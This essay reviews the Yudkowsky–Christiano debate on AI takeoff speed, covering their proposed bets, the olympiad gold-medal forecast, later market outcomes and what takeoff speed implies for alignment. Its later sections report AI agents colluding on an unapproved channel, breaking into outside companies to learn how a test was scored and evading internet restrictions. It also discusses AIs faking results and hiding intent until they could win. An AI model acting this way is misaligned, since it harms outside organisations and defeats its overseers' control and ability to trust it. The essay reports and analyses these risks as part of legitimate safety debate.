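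Their shared respect for ordinary forecasting also made it harder to find a bet. Yudkowsky said that each of them thought the present world looked the way his own view predicted, so each expected the other to bet against the standard forecast. Christiano was willing to do that in machine learning, where he thought he could beat superforecasters. He proposed that Yudkowsky adopt the superforecasters' predictions on any question while Christiano bet against them. Yudkowsky didn't think he should put effort into learning to beat forecasters in particular fields just to prove a point, and Christiano said that was fair. Christiano also admitted that bets about numbers might only show which of them knew more numbers.

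Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI's earnings low even if its abilities jumped, so most of the quantities on Christiano's list, including industry sizes and the value of AI products, would not have settled their disagreement. Tests of ability don't have this problem, but Yudkowsky had no particular trend in mind, so he would have had to bet on many at once.

### A basket of trends

Yudkowsky compared such a bet to buying options, contracts that pay out if a price moves past some level. He argued that Christiano should sell cheap insurance against trends breaking upward if he thought the world was orderly. But Yudkowsky expected Christiano to charge the market rate, just as Christiano wouldn't sell cheap protection against a crash in American shares. Yudkowsky took the high price of that protection as a sign that prices jump even in markets full of clever investors.

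Cotra didn't see why Christiano, who trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did, should value options below the market price. Christiano said that markets jump much less often than option prices imply, partly because people pay extra for options that pay out in a crash. He was also happy to sell options on sharp rises at better than market odds. This confused Yudkowsky, who remembered that Christiano expected the economy to take off. Christiano explained that he had bet on that by buying shares in AI companies. The analogy failed because Christiano expected jumps to be about as rare as the record suggested, not rarer, and the two men never compared figures for how rare that was.

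Christiano said he would bet as soon as Yudkowsky gave him some way to measure how often trends break upward. He later sketched such a bet in the comments, with invented figures. If Yudkowsky gave each of five surprising events a 20% chance, Christiano gave each 5%, and none happened, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4.

A larger basket of trends would work better. Suppose they pick 20 trends in AI and other technologies and agree on how to fit a line to each. A trend breaks upward if, three years later, it is at least two years ahead of its line. Suppose also that Christiano gives each trend a 5% chance of breaking and Yudkowsky gives each 20%, so Christiano expects one break and Yudkowsky expects four. If Yudkowsky pays Christiano $250 at the start and Christiano pays him $100 for every break, each expects to make $150.

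| Trends that break | Yudkowsky's gain | Chance on Christiano's figure | Chance on Yudkowsky's figure | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$250 | 36% | 1% | 31 to 1 for Christiano |
| 1 | −$150 | 38% | 6% | 6.5 to 1 for Christiano |
| 2 | −$50 | 19% | 14% | 1.4 to 1 for Christiano |
| 3 | $50 | 6% | 21% | 3.4 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| 4 | $150 | 1% | 22% | 16 to 1 for Yudkowsky |

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano has to say which trends will break, and both can collect within three years. The percentages depend on trends breaking independently, but one new training method could break half the AI trends at once. Choosing trends from different fields would reduce this problem, and a cap on the payout would limit Christiano's losses.

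The bet also requires the two men to have different probabilities, and it isn't clear that they did. Yudkowsky said he might not take a portfolio bet if Christiano offered one. He thought other people might look at the price and be surprised by how unpredictable Christiano already considered the world. If so, they agreed more about ordinary technology than they seemed to, and disagreed mainly about AGI.

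They did find one clear difference in the comments, over whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Christiano calculated that even a bet on this would settle little. If he gave something a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 12%, Christiano would have to win eight such bets in a row to shift the odds between their views twofold.

### The quarrel over track records

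Christiano pressed so hard for bets because Yudkowsky had claimed that past events supported his own view. In his rebuttal, Yudkowsky wrote that the kind of person convinced by Christiano's essay had been "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano thought this was condescending and wrong. He said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to Yudkowsky's picture, and that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him much.

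Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said so beforehand. In the comments, he granted that Christiano understood far more than the people who had nodded along with Hanson, but insisted that being unsurprised afterwards earns little credit. He did credit Dario Amodei, who he thought had clearly predicted the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

That is a reasonable standard, but Yudkowsky didn't meet it either. In 2016 he wrote that AlphaGo's existence was "still blowing my mind", and he never claimed to have foreseen it. An event favours one view over another only if the first view gave it a higher probability. Yudkowsky could fairly say that AlphaGo counted against anyone who had confidently predicted slow progress in Go, but he had no evidence that Christiano had done so. He had a stronger case against Hanson, who had argued with him in public years earlier, though one reader objected that neither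 man had made forecasts precise enough to score. Another reader complained that critics applied this strict standard to Yudkowsky's successes but not to his mistakes.

Yudkowsky may also have misremembered the forecasts for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He recalled superforecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance, but a reader found that its chance was about 65% on two public forecasting sites just before the match, with little change over the previous month. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of some other group. Readers did find evidence that AlphaGo had surprised people earlier. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had written that at the current rate programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. Forecasters seemed surprised in January 2016 when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, but they had adjusted by the time it played Lee Sedol.

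Christiano's main point was that if he and Yudkowsky would make the same forecasts about everything before the end, nothing that happens before the end can give either of them a better record. He didn't mind if their real disagreement had no early test, but he thought Yudkowsky shouldn't then claim that events kept proving him right. Likewise, if both men give a trend a 90% chance of continuing, Christiano can't count its continuing as evidence for slow takeoff.

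### How readers reacted

One reader surveyed others about their views before and after reading the first debate, on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). Among the 35 who replied, the average rose from 5.2 to 6.1 and the median from 5 to 7. This surprised some commenters, who had found Yudkowsky angry and hard to follow. One thought Yudkowsky was avoiding bets and making his theory impossible to refute. Another pointed out that he had made many arguments, while Christiano had mostly been describing views to find a bet. The respondents were volunteers who had finished a very long chat log, so they may not have been typical.

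In an open discussion that MIRI held after publishing the last log, Christiano said that he usually answered with probabilities, while Yudkowsky would fall back on saying that the future is hard to predict. Another participant, Matthew Gray, also had the impression that Christiano was willing to "go specific" about near-term AI and Yudkowsky wasn't. Ngo warned against reading too much into such impressions, because other people look equally vague to someone who knows more than they do and to someone who is overconfident. He suggested that people stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview for a while and try to work out Yudkowsky's conclusions for themselves, in the hope of finding clearer points of disagreement.

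### Whether a good theory can lack an early test

A reader of the second log compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a steam engine with a part missing. People can push the broken locomotive at walking pace, but it produces no power until somebody fits the part, and then it quickly reaches full speed. Someone who understood engines could know this in advance and still predict the same slow speeds as everybody else until the part was fitted. So a view can be well supported even if its main claim can't be tested early. Another reader answered that real steam engines began as weak, wasteful pumps and took generations to become powerful, which is the pattern Christiano expected of AI.

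But the person who understands engines has usually learned about them from other tests, such as measuring the pressure in a boiler. A theory of intelligence good enough to predict a sudden takeoff should also have some unusual implications for animals, brains or existing AI. Yudkowsky tried to provide some with his arguments about human evolution, but these mostly explained facts people already knew.

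Yudkowsky was also claiming both that AGI will improve suddenly, which may have no early test, and that the trends people draw often break, which can be tested at any time. Christiano pointed out that for any trend a gradualist expects to stay smooth, Yudkowsky should give a lower probability that it will, so Christiano could start naming trends. Yudkowsky never fully answered this. When he used AlphaGo to support his view of AGI, he was relying on the testable claim, so it was fair to ask him for probabilities.

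A reader who mostly shared Yudkowsky's outlook gave an example from economics of a deeper theory publicly out-predicting a trend line. In the 1960s, many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a line fitted to past figures that showed inflation falling when unemployment rose. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps used a theory of how people form expectations to argue that the relationship would break down, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Their prediction was about statistics that governments already published, so people could check it without waiting for a catastrophe.

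Another comment proposed a similar bet about ageing. Its writer expected the main diseases of old age to share an underlying cause, much as Yudkowsky expected many abilities to share a core of generality. If so, researchers who fixed that cause should suddenly be able to make mice live much longer. Researchers could settle this bet in an ordinary laboratory, though the result would be only weak evidence about AI.

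## How the stated forecasts have turned out

Only one question on which Yudkowsky and Christiano gave different odds has since been settled: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, who sit two papers of four and a half hours. Each paper has three problems worth seven points each, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

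### The olympiad bet

Both men gave their odds in comments in November 2021, when the Metaculus forecast was about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into it before going higher. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and settled on 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the hardest problem.

In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at that olympiad, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge researchers had already set for AI.

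In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs from DeepMind's model, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs independently. Both models worked in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limits.

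The result doesn't fit every condition of the Grand Challenge, which asked for proofs that a computer could check and an AI that anyone could download. Yudkowsky had objected to the second condition in 2021, and said his 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said it was also unclear whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of the year. He also worried that after a long delay, developers might have adjusted their system to suit the problems, but both companies announced their results within days of the contest. The market resolved to yes, and according to a reader of his post, Christiano confirmed it.

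Christiano's 4% forecast came out right, though his definition of the hardest problem helped him. He defined it as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arrangements). In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students had fully solved. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof had also taken up to three days on some problems. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, which both models missed.

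### What one bit of evidence is worth

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and someone who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should now favour him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84).

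Even a twofold shift may be too much. Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One reader suggested a factor of about 1.05. Yudkowsky had also thought that a gold medal probably wouldn't happen. Early prices in the Manifold market ranged from about 40% to 58%, so the traders did better than either man.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Given his 8% forecast for a gold medal, the second change implies that he put the chance of one at about 13% if takeoff was going to be hard and about 6% if it wasn't. He reasoned that a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors, rather than the smooth scaling of machine learning, would determine the pace of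 takeoff. He added that he would update less if the AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

The way AI won the medal is also a reason to update less about takeoff. Readers of Christiano had discussed winning with special-purpose tools, and one who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought a program that only did geometry could score 14 points in some years. Instead, two of the best-funded AI companies won with general language models. AlphaProof and a companion geometry program had also won silver the year before, one point short of gold. Christiano had given a bronze or silver perhaps a 20% chance and said it wouldn't change his mind.

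So the result is some evidence that powerful AI will come sooner than Christiano expected, and weaker evidence that it will come suddenly. He had said beforehand that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous, because few people had worked on automated proof and there was hardly any trend to extend.

### How fast AI passes through the human range

Christiano expected AI to "move slowly through the human range on many tasks", taking years rather than decades (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He offered to forecast how long AI would need to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an olympiad medallist (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky forecast only that such transitions would keep getting shorter.

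Mathematics is a fairly good test because humans have taken the same exam. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) reports that a computer-science student who didn't much like mathematics scored 40% on the MATH benchmark, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Google's Minerva beat the student's score in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 beat the medallist's in September 2024, though o1 was tested on a sample of the problems.

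| Field | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Strong club player, 1977 | Deep Blue beats the world champion, 1997 | 20 years |
| Go | Strong amateur, 2012 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 years |
| MATH problems | The student's score, 2022 | The medallist's score, 2024 | 2¼ years |
| Programming contests | Median contestant, early 2022 | OpenAI's system outscores every team at the student world finals, September 2025 | 3½ years |

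Both forecasts fit these figures. The later passages took years, as Christiano said, and were much shorter than the one in chess. The comparison with Go is less clear because the starting points differ. Go programs took decades to get from beginner to strong amateur, so the later passages are much shorter than Go's if measured from beginner level, but not if measured from strong amateur level. Neither man had said how many years he expected, so the figures can't show whose forecast was better.

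AI scores have risen even faster on FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians. Its hardest tier contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. The best AI score on this tier was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. Epoch reported 19% for a Google model that November and 31% for an OpenAI model in January 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

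Corrections to the test explain part of that rise, from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months, but they can't explain all of it. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems for the tier, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier models had faced some questions whose official answers were wrong. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems.

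FrontierMath doesn't measure AI's progress through the human range, though. Its problems come from so many specialities that no single mathematician could be expected to solve most of them, and it has no benchmark scores for weak or strong mathematicians. An AI could therefore go from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them without anyone knowing when it overtook a typical professional.

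Both men were more interested in programming jobs than in programming contests. Yudkowsky expected that once AI was replacing most programmers paid $50,000 a year, it would soon replace most of those paid as much as a top Go player. AI agents now write a great deal of code, but they haven't replaced most programmers at either level, so the interval he expected to be short hasn't begun.

### Nvidia's markup

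Christiano's forecast about Nvidia was his clearest miss. In September 2021 he thought Nvidia sold its AI chips for ten times what they cost to make. He expected competition from Google and others to shrink this markup, and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other AI companies. He had made this bet over the previous year and lost, since Nvidia rose 70% and his other chip shares rose 50%. He said this result made him like the bet even more for the following year.

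By late October 2025 Nvidia's share price was about nine times what it had been on the day of the forecast. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips and which Christiano had offered as the comparison, had risen about two and a half times, and Google's parent company had nearly doubled. Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, came closest to Nvidia, rising almost eight times.

The markup grew as well. Nvidia kept about 65 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs in the financial year that ended in January 2022, and about 75 cents three years later, so its average price rose from under three times cost to about four times. These figures cover all its products, so they aren't comparable with Christiano's tenfold estimate for AI chips. Quarterly revenue rose about fifteenfold between mid-2021 and mid-2026. Christiano also predicted an "eventual move away from GPUs" without giving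 a date. Anthropic took a step in that direction in October 2025, when it agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips.

This forecast is somewhat relevant to takeoff because Christiano expects high profits to attract competitors who close any large lead. He had said that Nvidia led partly because there wasn't much money in the market yet. The market then grew to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Nvidia kept most of it for years. This is evidence that a leader can stay ahead for a long time, but not that one can appear suddenly, because Nvidia had built its lead over more than a decade.

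### Income from coding tools

Christiano forecast that income from Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. This forecast can't be clearly judged if taken literally, because OpenAI withdrew the original Codex from sale to developers in 2023 and later reused the name. If it is extended to AI coding tools in general, it was much too low.

| Date | Forecast, starting from $10 million in September 2021 | What companies reported |
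|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $43 million | GitHub Copilot has over a million paying users, worth roughly $100 million a year or more |
| November 2025 | $180 million | Cursor and Claude Code each pass $1 billion a year |
| February 2026 | $210 million | Claude Code alone passes $2.5 billion a year |

The two products in the middle row together earned more than ten times the forecast. Growing from $10 million to $2 billion in just over four years means income multiplied by about 3.5 a year on average, so it must have more than tripled in at least one year. Christiano had expected machine translation to grow mostly in years when its value less than tripled. By that standard, the growth of coding tools has probably been jumpy, since most of the dollar growth came in the last year or so.

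Yudkowsky can't claim much credit for this, because he had allowed for either stagnation or a leap. The leap was closer to what happened. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of developers, 44% said they were already using AI tools in their work. He would have won the bet he suggested, that progress would not follow Christiano's curve, but so would anyone else who took that side.

He was more specific about what might exist by 2031 if there was still no AGI, including self-driving cars, a "super Codex", and AI girlfriends that had caused a moral panic and become a $100 billion industry. The moral panic came early. In July 2025 xAI released an anime-style companion, and that September the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children. The industry is still small, and the analytics firm Appfigures expected companion apps to earn about $120 million in 2025.

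### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that falsified Christiano's view. EfficientZero, a program from a university group, had apparently learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. He considered this line of work the most important current approach to AGI, and DeepMind had put serious effort into it.

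In the debates, Rohin Shah first pointed out that EfficientZero's average score was 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that the right measure was how much more practice the older program would need to play as well, not the score. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as much, comparing EfficientZero with a version of MuZero that reuses old frames. The figure of 200 million frames turned out to be for that version too, and ordinary MuZero had needed 20 billion.

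Christiano thought the true gain was probably more than fourfold, but he didn't find it very surprising. He roughly estimated that progress on this benchmark had been fourfold one year, twofold the next, and then fourfold again. The previous record for learning from so little play belonged to SPR, a small academic group's program that was better than MuZero at predicting what would happen next in a game. MuZero had never held that record. EfficientZero combined this kind of prediction with MuZero's method of planning ahead, and he guessed that any academic in the field would have expected the combination to do well. If DeepMind had tried just as hard to improve on this benchmark and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

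Yudkowsky answered that AGI might also come from a line of research that few people had worked on since the last prototype. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more people working on it than language models had in 2021, and at least a thousand times as many as EfficientZero's area of research. He said he would be truly surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work. It hasn't so far, and the most capable systems since then have come from work on language models, which was already among the better-funded parts of the field.

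Yudkowsky then asked Christiano how surprised he would be if one company released very good machine translation in 2022. Christiano said he would need to know the economics, but that ten competent people could quite plausibly do much better than Google Translate. Neither gave a probability. By 2024, general language models were beating specialised systems in the main annual translation contest. The advance therefore came from a central area of AI with many competitors, though not from companies working mainly on translation.

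### Which forecasts tested the deeper disagreement

Christiano has said that the olympiad bet hardly tested his and Yudkowsky's beliefs about takeoff. Income from coding tools could have tested them if Yudkowsky had given odds on whether it would grow smoothly. He did not, so the outcome mainly shows that Christiano underestimated how fast that income would grow.

The best test on record came out of the argument about EfficientZero. Christiano said that big AI applications "achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded" would seriously challenge his view. The nearest candidate since then is Midjourney, which had about a dozen employees when it opened its image generator to the public in 2022 and reportedly earned around $200 million the following year. Its success falls short of what Christiano described, because OpenAI and Google had already shown comparable systems. Midjourney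 had built a good business in a field that large companies were also working on.

The lack of such a surprise therefore supports Christiano's view, but only weakly, because Yudkowsky's view allows for surprises without implying that one will happen in any given five years. If Yudkowsky had given one a 20% chance over that period and Christiano 5%, its absence would shift the odds towards Christiano by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. That would offset only about a quarter of the one bit of evidence that Yudkowsky gained from the olympiad.

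Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that he would be mildly surprised if, in ten years, AI was a pretty big deal and there was still no AGI. AI is already a big deal, but the ten years don't end until 2031.

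## What takeoff speed changes about danger and preparation

Christiano and Yudkowsky both feared capable AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and a slow takeoff doesn't remove that danger. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, published in December 2021, Christiano said that expecting a slower takeoff might not change how afraid he was very much. He guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes humanity's future 10–20% worse on average. He thought a complete failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value.

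### A failure that needs no sudden jump

Christiano compared a misaligned AI to an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. One such employee can still do useful work and does limited harm. But Christiano imagined perhaps ten such AIs for every human, doing almost all the important mental work and running most armies. People couldn't easily take the work back, because nobody else could do it as cheaply and because the AIs might by then control the means of replacing them. He expected people to understand less and less of what was going on, like a rich man who keeps giving his staff instructions that are never carried out, rather than to lose a war.

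This could take years, with plenty of visible problems on the way. Suppose a company catches an AI faking its weekly results and starts judging it on the whole month. The faking stops and the AI goes on making money. Christiano told Filan he worried that this kind of fix would work on every failure anyone had seen, leaving only those that people would discover after they had lost the power to punish the AI for them. So developers in a gradual takeoff could have many chances to correct mistakes and use them all on the wrong problem.

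### Which preparations are worth making

Takeoff speed has a larger effect on how people should prepare. In a fast takeoff, whoever builds the first decisive AI controls the outcome, so it matters most that that developer has a complete method for aligning it. In a slow takeoff, many companies and governments compete, with nobody in control. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should try to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should prepare to influence governments and companies.

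Christiano also expected most alignment research to happen late, with AIs doing much of it. He told Filan that one to five years would probably pass between AI doubling human productivity and AI making human work obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance of this taking only a month. An example with invented figures shows how much the length of takeoff could affect the amount of alignment research. Suppose 500 people work on alignment for the ten years before takeoff. Suppose also that during takeoff, AI does as much research as 100,000 people, and companies put 5% of it into alignment. A three-year takeoff would then add 15,000 researcher-years to the 5,000 that people had already done, while a one-month takeoff would add about 400.

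The extra work helps only if people can trust it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AIs more and more in their safety work. Checking everything these AIs produce slows the research down, but not checking gives the AIs an opportunity to take over. Companies would therefore need some way to trust the AIs doing this research before those AIs had finished working out how to make AI trustworthy.

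People who expect early warnings also have a reason to build organisations that look for them. One such organisation, METR, began as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023.

A slow takeoff could also make the problem harder. One reader of Christiano's 2018 essay pointed out that in a fast takeoff, an aligned AI only has to be capable enough to stop anyone from building a misaligned one. In a slow takeoff, it may have to stay safe while competing with misaligned AIs that companies are already using. Another reader agreed that neither case was strictly easier and preferred plans that would work in both, since the real situation would probably be messier than either.

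### Why Yudkowsky expected the same ending

In his rebuttal, Yudkowsky imagined a slow takeoff that met Christiano's definition. In this scenario, somebody uses a successor to GPT-3 to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and permit more housing. The world economy doubles in the four years it takes real AGI to arrive, but Yudkowsky concluded that "everyone still dies".

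Yudkowsky expected attempts at alignment to fail even if a developer noticed the danger and paused to work on it, and he expected somebody else to go ahead anyway. He thought that an AI able to transform the world quickly would already be powerful enough to foom if its alignment failed. Sensible developers, in his view, would hold it back until they could use it to stop everyone else from ending the world. But if reaching that point took much longer than six months, or if others had similar technology, he thought another developer would build a fatal system first.

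A longer takeoff makes the second reason stronger, because more developers have time to catch up. If ten developers could each build such a system, and each is 90% likely to hold back, there is a 35% chance that all ten do. That figure assumes they decide independently, which would be false if a government made them all stop, as it could.

Christiano partly agreed. He told Filan that if there was no clear remedy to ask for, people who heard about the risk would answer that somebody worse would build the AI if they didn't. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic Eases AI Safety Restrictions to Avoid Slowing Development* (2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

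### The argument about Covid

Christiano wrote in 2018 that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where crazy things were already happening and probably "everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky replied that people were supposedly freaking out about Covid too, yet rich countries that had got most of the vaccine they needed weren't rushing to build more factories, and regulators kept to their usual pace. He granted that the world was alarmed in some sense, but said politicians weren't even discussing the measures that would immediately occur to an effective altruist (a member of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good).

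He was warning people not to imagine that a dramatic event would prove them right and win everyone over to their favourite policies. He said this wasn't an argument for fast takeoff. But if he is right, a slow takeoff is less valuable, because early warning helps only if people respond usefully.

During Covid, frightened governments closed borders and schools and spent trillions of dollars, but neglected some cheaper measures that would have helped. The comparison may even be too hopeful for AI, because Covid killed people every day and AI's early failures might kill nobody. Christiano made a similar point to Filan, saying that people learn about aeroplane safety because accidents force them to. With AI, they might see a failure, fix that one system and decide that the problem was over.

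Yudkowsky also used the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, to argue that a response can be sudden. There didn't have to be a smaller attack first, such as a small plane killing 100 people, or a news story a tenth as big the year before. Even if there had been a smaller attack, the world's response would still have jumped after the larger one. In the same way, years of mild concern about AI could turn into strict controls within weeks of one bad enough event.

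Near the end of the first debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the last six months before a catastrophe. Christiano said he cared a lot about that period and expected the situation to be clearer by then. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about other people's ability to notice. He had earlier described people looking around nervously and privately wondering if he was right, while nobody was allowed to say so in public.

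Christiano had moved closer to this view by June 2022, when he published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In it, he agreed that there might be no consensus about the danger until dangerous systems already existed, and that the world might respond unproductively even with a consensus.

### What people noticed in 2026

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the attack in *Brief Independent Investigation of Agents' Behavior, Reasoning and Collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its roughly 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

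The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on the 20th, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

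This was the kind of evidence Christiano had hoped for. He had told Filan he wasn't convinced that misaligned AIs would all behave well until they could seize everything. He thought some might reveal themselves for a small prize, such as an island in the Caribbean or a better performance review. Agents that attack a company to learn how a test is scored fit this description closely. But they don't rule out that other AIs are waiting for a better opportunity, which is the problem with the concealment threshold.

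### What changed and what didn't

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after giving the model its highest risk rating, "Critical", for hacking ability. The released version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The problem recurred on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet Curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, as well as their testing and use with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters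 in *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model After Internal Safety Tests, WSJ Reports* (2026).

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that training hadn't removed the underlying behaviour. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra Ran Simulated Supply-Chain Attacks in UK Government Tests* (2026) that an early version of Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, more than four times the 6.3% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, and Astra may also be better at completing such attacks.

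In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman agreed. Two days later, President Trump said AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump Says a Strong, Smart President Is the Only "Guardrail" AI Needs* (2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *"Robust Internal Control"* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

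On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New "Super Intelligence" Czar* (2026). The next day, people from AI companies, including some who had recently left, told a New York City Council hearing about the risks, according to KSAT's *AI Industry Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council as Local Governments Take Up Safety...* (2026).

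Christiano was right that alarm would come before AI could overpower humanity. It came while economic growth was still ordinary, which was earlier than he expected. Yudkowsky was right that governments would respond in their own way, and an accord without legal force is far from what either man would have asked for. But Yudkowsky had thought developers who saw an AI avoiding detection would most likely be pleased with it. He called the alternative, in which they got scared and backed off, death with "unrealistic amounts of dignity". OpenAI did back off, at least for a while, and gave up a planned release to do so.

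Google still announced its next leading model two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, though with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon Is Built for Longer Work Tasks* (2026). This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that somebody will always go ahead, because nobody has shown that Google's model had the same problem.

### Many chances before the one that counts

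The best reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism about slow takeoff is that people can learn from failures that don't kill them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first "critical" try, when failure would be irreversible. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejected.

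A gradual takeoff gives developers several generations of AI to learn from, but it doesn't determine whether their fixes make later AIs safer. Suppose the first AI has an 80% chance of having goals that would be fatal in a much more capable system. If what developers learn from each generation halves that chance, it falls to 2.5% after five generations. If their fixes only teach AIs to avoid getting caught, it stays at 80%.

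MIRI expects something closer to the second result. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, divide the future into the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but need them to work in the second. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book in Asterisk magazine, that this argument needs the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky used to defend. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that it doesn't, because even if AI improves slowly, there will be a first time that a system could defeat humanity if it tried.

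Harms is right that slow progress doesn't remove that moment. But slower progress makes the last safe system more similar to the first dangerous one, so a method that worked on the safe system is more likely to work on the dangerous one. If they are a few months of ordinary progress apart, most of what developers have learned should still apply. MIRI's case then depends on the change in the AI's situation, since a system that could win has reasons to act that a slightly weaker one lacked. Developers can study this only indirectly, for example by convincing a weaker system in a test that it could win, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

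Yudkowsky doesn't think a clever theory would solve the problem either. He wants people to stop building more powerful AI and find ways to make humans more intelligent before resuming, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt. Takeoff speed matters to that plan too, because governments need time to negotiate a halt, and frightening but survivable incidents may persuade them to try.
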